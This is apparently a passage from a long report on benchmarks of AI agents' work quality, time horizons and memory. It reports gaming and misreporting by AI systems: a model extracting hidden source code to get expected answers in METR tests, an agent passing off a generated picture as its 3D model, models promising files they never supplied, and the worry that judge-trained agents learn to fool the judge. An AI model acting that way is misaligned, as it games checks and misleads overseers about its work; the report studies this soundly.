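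Brand and Burnham also criticise how clean the tests are. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval give the agent exactly the files it needs. *APEX-Agents* adds duplicate files and unrelated projects, which is closer to a real shared drive, though they can't say whether the mess is realistic. None of the three tests requires an agent to know a company's general policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham also wonder what freelancers left out of the old projects they handed over for $41 each. Clean files seem more realistic to them for freelancers than for employees, because a freelancer usually starts with little background, while an employee's work depends much more on what happened before the task and what happens after it. If Ruth's renewals deck were a project in the Remote Labor Index, the brief would already define "renewal", and the test would end before her manager mentioned the pie charts.

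## Whether the work meets professional standards

Poor quality was the most common fault in agents' freelance projects, so a lack of judgment and taste may be holding agents back. Evidence from research projects supports this explanation, but evidence from office work mostly doesn't, because experts now usually rate an agent's documents at least as highly as a professional's.

Judgment covers at least three abilities: recognising good work, producing it, and choosing what is worth doing. Ruth uses the first when she decides that a deck is ready to send, the second when she makes such a deck, and the third when she looks into why customers left instead of breaking the figures down by another region. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an editor may spot a weak chapter at once but be unable to write a better one.

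### Office documents

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models produce office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks for OpenAI, covering 44 occupations. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes.

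For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare a model's deliverable with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The experts can sometimes guess which deliverable is the model's, since Grok's name occasionally appeared in its deliverables.

The best model in the first tests, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham found a top score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has run GDPval tasks on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. But according to Brand and Burnham, its version only compares models with one another, so it can't measure how often they match a professional.

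Patwardhan and colleagues used software to group the experts' written explanations of why a model lost. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they never supplied. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Bad taste was rarely the obvious reason for a loss. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, while Claude's documents and slides looked best.

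Many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were still usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed them to more experts, those experts rated roughly 48% acceptable but worse than the professional's, and about 29% bad or catastrophic. In the other 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version. Experts comparing the same pair of deliverables agree only 71% of the time, so some losses depend on who is grading.

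GPT-5 also lost points because it didn't look at its own files. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to turn every page into an image and inspect the result before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. In most of the remaining cases, GPT-5 must have looked at the slides and either missed the error, failed to fix it, or treated it as acceptable, and only the last of these would be a failure of taste.

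GDPval requires little judgment about what the client wants, because the prompts describe it in detail. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. These shorter prompts are closer to the message Ruth got from her manager.

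Even a model that usually matches professionals leaves someone to work out which of its deliverables are good. Experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, against 404 minutes to do the task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for an expert who tries the model once and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

model's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

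Suppose a model works as fast as GPT-5, which takes about 4.5 minutes, and succeeds as often as GPT-5.5. Then the expert needs

4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404 ≈ 175 minutes

On these figures, the expert would save more time if the model could reliably tell which deliverables had failed than if its work were perfect. Reliable detection would save the 109 minutes spent checking, even if the work got no better, while perfect work would save the 61 minutes spent redoing failures.

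### Why media projects score so much lower

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare its work with a professional's, but they sample very different work. Most GDPval tasks involve producing text and Microsoft Office files, and the test leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Most Remote Labor Index projects involve producing visual or audio work, such as an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

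GPT-5.5's results vary with the medium, which points to weak perception and poor use of design software. If the problem were a general lack of taste, it should lose at reports and slides too. However, GDPval's detailed prompts might hide some bad taste, and Brand and Burnham note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely the experts' judgments match those of paying customers. An expert might reward a good-looking document that a customer couldn't use.

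The grading times also suggest that a lack of refined taste was not the agents' main problem on the early freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues report that their reviewers took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a deliverable was acceptable, and still nearly always agreed with one another. Reviewers don't need refined taste to reject a childlike drawing. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviewers to agree less as agents' work gets more complex, and taste may then matter more.

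### An automated judge that accepted too much

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an agent could recognise good freelance work. It built a judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the judge's threshold using four earlier models, so that it accepted about as much of their work as human reviewers had, 3.3% overall. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

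| Model | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Across 240 projects, these rates mean the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables while people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were wrong.

The judge's ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This makes it useful for tracking which models are improving, but an agent working alone has to decide whether one particular file is ready to send. The correlation also doesn't show that the judge could pick the best of several drafts of the same project. Ranking models is easier, because mistakes about individual projects partly cancel out over 240 of them.

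For its bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the model. A judge has to open the model and examine its geometry to notice the substitution, and the Center thinks a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

The project seems to have failed more because the agent couldn't use the software than because it lacked taste, since the picture was good and the model was not. But the agent also showed poor judgment, because a designer who couldn't build the model would at least know that a picture of a different room was no use to the client.

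The judge's errors are just as hard to attribute. Its threshold came from cruder work, where ugly pictures and broken files often went together. If newer models improve the look of their work faster than its substance, a judge that relies on appearance will become too generous, even if it judges appearance accurately. To test whether the errors come from poor software use or low standards, a person could open every file and give the judge clear pictures from all sides. If the judge then agreed with human reviewers, poor software use was the problem, but if it was still too generous, its standards were too low.

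### Code that passes its tests

In programming, it is easier to judge separately whether work functions and whether it is good, because software can check whether a program works. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, took code changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

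METR also gave the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections were about taste. Maintainers turned down some changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke another part of the program or didn't solve the problem, and the tests had missed these failures. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

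The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines. Earlier, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much harder tasks, where the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. METR warns against comparing the two results directly.

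### Two rejected research papers

In research, agents have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's main research question, six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to powerful chips. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

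The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution, and the writing, which one author called "dense and heavily hedged". One agent's paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had 15.

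The agents began well, with first hypotheses that both authors said resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on the ambitious ones within about ten hours. In one project, the agent had to design a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model learned from. It ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The author called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

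Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the same faults. Across 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they treated a fatal flaw in the data much like a minor complaint. This suggests that AI can recognise bad research before it can produce good research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

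Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a clearer gap between recognising and producing. He asked models about 40 previously unstudied research questions, taken from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that 98% of them were unstudied. In ordinary answers to the same questions, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. Building the answer from the model's separate judgment raised this to 95%. The fault was therefore in how Astra wrote its answers, and a change outside the model fixed it.

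No fix that simple has yet worked for the research agents. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, and most of the failures recurred. The new agent found a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for writing.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the agents' versions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team also disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly, or got stuck on an early conclusion. The agents ignored page limits and left more than half of their model budget unspent, which looks more like losing track of instructions and resources than poor taste. Still, the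 reviewers objected mainly to choices that more time or computing would not have corrected.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Several groups have tested choice more directly, again in science. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models found the right topics and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue. More background reading and more proposals didn't help much. The research agents likewise started from sensible ideas but couldn't turn them into a convincing study.

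Another test, *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), asked eight models to choose the next direction for a piece of research from several options. They often preferred one that the original authors had not recommended. Many of these preferences held when the options were reordered, so the models seem to have consistent preferences that differ from the authors'. This doesn't prove the preferences are bad, because the authors may have overlooked a better idea. *IdeaTaste* has the same limitation, since a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might still have been worth pursuing.

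*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. Each model designs experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. A model that reaches the best human expert's score with half as much computing counts as having twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The margin of error on the three-month figure is wide, from 1.7 to 5 months, and the test covers only the choice of experiments, not the choice of problem.

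The newest models also seem to have better ideas for experiments. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came up with most of the proposals judged to be non-obvious and to go beyond the paper. Having a model work as a team of researchers didn't measurably improve its proposals on average. However, the results were audited by language models, which may miss some of the same problems as the models that wrote the proposals.

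Weakness at choosing what to do probably limits AI agents more in research jobs than in most remote work. Clients usually tell freelancers what to make, and bookkeepers rarely have to decide which question deserves a month of effort. Ruth's job falls in between. Her manager chose the subject of the deck, but she had to decide which explanation for the lost renewals was worth investigating.

### Whether taste can be trained

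Even if poor taste is the limit today, training might remove it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on the scientific community's preferences, measured by citations. The training data was 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from a set of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts and had to pick the more cited paper.

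Training raised one mid-sized model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, close to the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without this training. Accuracy also rose on papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, from 71.7% to 83.1%. Tong and colleagues then used this model as a judge to train a second one to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair, and training rewarded the ideas that won most often. The trained model's ideas beat those of the untrained version.

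This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict which work a community will value. It is weaker evidence of taste, because papers also get cited for being on a popular topic. In one example, the judge favoured a paper partly because optimisation algorithms stay relevant longer than methods for producing training data. That may be a sound way to predict citations, but it has little to do with how good either paper is. The second model only wrote proposals, so its wins can't show that the research would have succeeded.

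Commercial work has no freely available record like citations, so developers would need experts to judge it. At an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, 720,341 comparisons would take one expert about 360 years of full-time work. Training might need far fewer comparisons, but expert judgments also conflict more often than citation counts do, so each one is less informative.

A convincing demonstration would start with a judge trained on experts' verdicts and tested on occupations and models absent from its training data. The judge would have to match the experts' acceptance rate as well as their ranking, so on the Remote Labor Index it should accept about 6% of GPT-5.5's work instead of 18%. Developers would then use this judge to train an agent, leave the agent's tools unchanged, and ask new experts to compare its work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The agent would have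 learned something about quality if these experts accepted more of its work than before training. If only the judge's acceptance rate rose, the agent would have learned to get work past the judge, perhaps by submitting more attractive pictures of rooms it hadn't modelled.

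## How success changes with the length of the task

An agent that does an hour's work well may still ruin a week's work, because a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake it doesn't notice. If such mistakes were the main thing keeping agents out of remote jobs, agents should do steadily worse as tasks get longer. They do on software tasks, but they fail short freelance projects about as often as long ones, and they do only slightly worse on written workplace problems as the problems get longer.

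### How METR measures a time horizon

For METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed specialists on software and research tasks that ranged from one second to 16 hours of work. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₁₀ t

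Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and METR chooses *a* and *b* to match the results. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

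A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. When agents get a task right, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed had about five years' experience on average but had never seen the project, so METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project could be much faster.

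| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first measurement) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 0.19 or less |

METR made all these measurements, but the GPT-5 row uses figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. For Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound at 50% success, because its test has few tasks that long and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

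Cheating makes recent models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, Sol's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. An employer would count a copied answer as a failure, but Sol might have done some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

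METR has since moved to harder tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five difficult tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizons. The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, the agents still fail half of the week-long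 tasks.

### A constant chance of failure

Since few test tasks last more than a week, anyone who wants to know how an agent would do on a month-long job needs a theory of how failures arise. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. Its chance of finishing is then

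p = 2^(−t/T)

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is what would happen if a long task consisted of many small steps, a mistake in any of them could be fatal, and the agent rarely recovered from one.

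If *T* is the 50% horizon, the model's 80% horizon is 0.32*T*, since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of *T*. An agent that finishes half of all 16-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

All four ratios in the table are below the 0.32 that the formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is close enough that Ord attributes the difference to noise, but Opus 4.5's is much lower. Its 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a 94% success rate, while METR's curve gives 80%.

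Opus 4.5 may have failed so many short tasks because some of them contained an obstacle it couldn't get past, however little time they took a person. If tasks differ like this, the average success rate drops quickly at first and then more slowly, because the tasks on which an agent survives the early part tend to be the ones it can do. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of METR's data found the same pattern in every model. The revised formula is

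p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the original model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Agents have a *k* of about 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. That ratio fits GPT-5 and perhaps Mythos Preview but is too high for Opus 4.5, which would need a *k* of about 0.48. Ord had also expected a low *k* for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when the full data gave it a value similar to other agents'.

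The unusual ratio may partly reflect measurement error. Data on any one model are noisy, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its horizon estimates. In January, it had re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, but most of the new values fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

The predicted success rate on long jobs depends heavily on the choice of formula. The next table compares three predictions for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's type of curve, drawn through Mythos Preview's two horizons as if the lower bound of 16 hours were exact.

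| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 13% |

A 160-hour job is roughly Ruth's first month. The highest predicted success rate for it is more than a hundred times the lowest, and we can't tell from METR's data which is right, because the curves differ most at lengths where there is little data. The curves also differ for very short tasks, where data is sparse too. Ord notes that the revised formula makes the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, and he calls that horizon deeply uncertain.

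People's success rate seems to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would leave them at 6% by 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that the data mix people of different skill. The more skilled people would account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the overall success rate would fall more slowly even if nobody corrected their mistakes.

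### What checking and retrying can do

On the constant-rate model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish a 160-hour job about one time in a thousand. But a firm needn't leave the agent alone for 160 hours. Suppose it cuts the job into 40 pieces of four hours and checks each one before the next begins. The agent gets a piece right 84% of the time. If the check catches every failure and the agent may retry once, the chance of ending up with a good piece is

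1 − 0.159² ≈ 0.975

and the chance of 40 good pieces in a row is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36%. A second retry raises it to about 85%.

Without checking, the agent would need a horizon of about 108 hours to reach 36% and nearly 690 hours to reach 85%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, getting there would take 10 months for the first and almost 20 for the second. Catching errors can therefore help with a long job as much as a large improvement in raw reliability.

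The check has to be very good, though. If it catches only 80% of failures, success is 21% with two retries instead of 85%, and only 23% with unlimited retries, because some bad pieces pass the check. Agents don't yet check their own work that well. The Center for AI Safety found that agents doing freelance projects were too optimistic about their work and seldom looked at it critically. Adding a separate critic improved the results, but the Center doesn't say by how much, and its automated judge was still far too lenient.

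Retrying also works only when the failure was bad luck. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Even perfect checking and endless retries would have raised the share of these tasks it completed from about half to about two thirds.

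Four-hour pieces would be easier than that for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, but even a few impossible ones could stop it from finishing a job alone. If one piece in twenty is beyond the agent, a 40-piece job has only a 13% chance of containing none. A person could still complete the job by doing those pieces, which would take eight hours on average, plus time for checking, instead of the 160 hours needed to do the whole job.

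Many long jobs are harder to split into separate pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Splitting such a job could make failure more likely, because if an agent's failure rate falls as it gets to know the task, starting afresh on each piece loses that benefit. With *k* at 0.6, the agent has a 6% chance of finishing the 160-hour job in one go, but less than one chance in 100,000 of getting 40 separate pieces right without checks. Perfect checks and up to two retries per piece would raise that to 49%.

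Some mistakes can't be undone. Ruth's firm can redo a draft that has a wrong figure in it, but it may lose the client if the wrong figure is in an email to them.

### Where length hardly matters

Longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index weren't harder for agents, although everything above assumes that longer tasks are. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professional who did them, and each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length.

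Ord's original formula would predict something very different. Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects, and the median project took 11.5 hours. If 15.8% were its pass rate on projects of that length, its horizon would be about 4.3 hours, and it should pass roughly 73% of two-hour projects and under 1% of 30-hour ones. The Center concluded that a time horizon describes this work badly and doesn't report one. Its examples are transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a professional does quickly and agents can't do, and coding and digital art, which take a person hours and some models minutes.

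Fable 5 passed fewer than 40 projects, too few to rule out a slight decline in success with length. The mix of work may also hide a decline. If agents are better at coding than at music, and the long projects include more coding and the short ones more music, agents could do worse on longer projects of each kind while the overall rate stayed flat. Even so, a client can't tell from the hours in a quote whether an agent could do the project.

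METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas beyond programming, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth in time horizons. But it excluded tests where the time a task takes people predicted an agent's success too poorly, so it doesn't contradict the freelance result.

The largest study of the question covers written answers to workplace problems. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of the work in each occupation, and had GPT-5 write short scenarios for them. Forty-one models answered, and people who had worked in the relevant occupation rated more than 60,000 answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 or above meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

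The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in the length of the task lowered the rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The slope, *b* in METR's formula, was 0.27, whereas Mertens and colleagues got 1.08 when they analysed METR's data in the same way. With that steeper slope, a tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate by 26 points.

Time horizons aren't very informative when the slope is this flat. The curve for all 41 models has a 50% horizon of around 100 hours and an 80% horizon of a few seconds. The flat slope also makes progress look faster than it is when measured by time horizon. For the best models, the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but their success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from 60% to just over 70% between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer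 to track success rates.

The slope was 0.29 in computing and mathematics and 0.14 in office and administrative work. In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, just under 50%. That rate showed no clear relation to task length, but 600 ratings are too few to rule out a decline like the one in computing.

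Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference from METR. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope, from 1.08 to 0.99. Bad estimates of how long tasks take could flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think the most likely reason is that the tasks are of different kinds. METR's tasks, such as finding a particular bug, often have one right answer, while workplace problems usually have many acceptable ones. In their theory, the curve is steep when longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another.

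The study is weak evidence about long jobs because no model had to do one. Each scenario was about 150 words long and supplied all the necessary information. The model replied once, in at most 700 words, without opening or editing any files. A real week of work contains hundreds of steps where an agent could go wrong, and a 700-word answer leaves most of them out. The study therefore shows only that models can write about long tasks nearly as well as about short ones. The freelance result is better evidence because those agents had to produce the whole deliverable.

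Data from inside OpenAI fall between these results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the length would reduce 46% to 21%, so the actual drop to 35% is much smaller. The type of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. However, researchers decide which tasks to give an agent and may hand over a long one only when it looks suitable.

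### What a long task may stand for

Longer tasks may be harder because they contain more steps, or because they more often contain one very hard step. They may also need more background knowledge, more memory, or more judgment. Each cause would need a different fix.

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and don't depend on earlier conversations, and software scores the results. So agents can't be failing the long ones because they don't know the company or have forgotten what a client said last month. They may be losing track as the context window fills, or letting small mistakes build up. Hard steps seem to be a cause too, since GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks every time. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, which suggests that mistakes were at least part of the problem.

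Longer office assignments also tend to be messier. An employee can export a table of renewals in a few minutes without further explanation. Finding out why renewals fell takes days, and she has to ask what the manager means, learn the client's history and decide which causes deserve attention. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

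This could explain why agents have much shorter horizons at work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the project and may have taken up to ten times as long as an expert. Naam attributes the remaining three- or fourfold difference to the messiness of real work.

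An 80% horizon can exaggerate such differences. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two October figures also gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, but adding ten percentage points to both success rates would raise it to about 30 minutes. Briefing an agent somewhat more clearly could therefore make its horizon look much longer.

METR's November tests suggest that models' judgment isn't improving as fast as the length of the tasks they can complete. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If recent models can handle a week of checkable work and still fail at these tasks, the ability to work for even longer may do little to help them in jobs that depend on good judgment.

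Researchers could separate the explanations directly by giving an agent a long task that a person had already done correctly up to the halfway point. If the agent then did as well as it does on tasks half as long, its own earlier mistakes had been the problem. If it kept failing, the second half must contain something it couldn't do, and the researchers could add background notes or a clearer brief to find out what. None of these studies did this. To run the test on Ruth's month, researchers would have to give the agent more than the finished files, because her work in the third and fourth weeks depends on what her manager told her in the first two.

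## Do agents get better with experience on the job?

By the end of her first month, Ruth needed far less of her manager's time than at the start. Controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents also improve with experience, though usually not by much. They go wrong more often by drawing a poor lesson from their experience, or by applying a good one where it no longer holds, than by being unable to store enough.

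### Five ways to carry experience forward

An agent can keep its whole history in a long context window or replace the history with a summary. It can also save notes to search later, or write instructions for a type of task, which developers call skills or playbooks. Developers can also use the experience to change the model's weights.

| Method | What it stores | How the agent recalls it | How it tends to fail |
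|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full history | The history is already in the window | The model relies on recent events and neglects earlier ones |
| Summary | A shortened history | The summary opens the next window | It drops a detail that matters later |
| Searchable notes | Facts, or records of past tasks | Software finds the closest matches | The search returns the wrong note, or too many |
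| Skills and playbooks | Instructions for a type of task | The agent loads them when a task looks similar | The instructions are wrong or out of date |
| New weights | Changes to the model itself | No lookup is necessary | The model loses older skills |

Choosing the right size for a note is hard. According to *REM* (2026), coding agents tend to store either isolated facts, which lose their connections, or whole records of past work, which bury the details that would identify them. In Ruth's job, "no pie charts" doesn't say which client hates them, while a full record of the week might mention the client once in thousands of lines. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) warns that loading too many notes adds noise, while loading too few can leave out something the agent needs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that even with the right note in view,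 an agent may overlook it or misjudge where it applies. For example, it might avoid pie charts for every client when only one hates them.

Agents also tend to get their notes at the start of a task, before they run into difficulty. *REM* proposes waiting until the agent is struggling, then showing it the relevant record and removing the record after one use.

An agent that keeps a playbook has to find the lesson and write it down. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), the agent attempts a task, reflects on the result and updates its playbook. Using a good skill file and writing one are different abilities. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies skill files with each task, while *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents write their own as they work through five streams of 100 subtasks. Published SkillsBench scores should be read with some care because *Evolve Where It Matters*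 (2026) found that tasks had changed between versions.

### Tests of recall

*LongMemEval* (2024) places facts in a long history of chats and asks about them in a later session. It tests whether an assistant can find a fact, combine facts from several sessions, keep track of time, notice that a fact has changed, and admit when the history doesn't contain the answer. Systems in 2024 did substantially worse over long histories. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems now score between 68% and 85%. It also notes that every correct answer is something a person literally said in the conversation, so the test measures only recall.

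MemoryAgentBench, introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), tests whether an agent can learn a new task as it works and replace outdated facts, as well as retrieve information and understand long texts. None of the methods tested mastered all four abilities.

### Measuring improvement

An agent may seem to improve only because the later tasks are easier, or seem to have learned a lot only because it was good to begin with. Comparing it with a copy that keeps no memory of earlier tasks helps rule out both errors.

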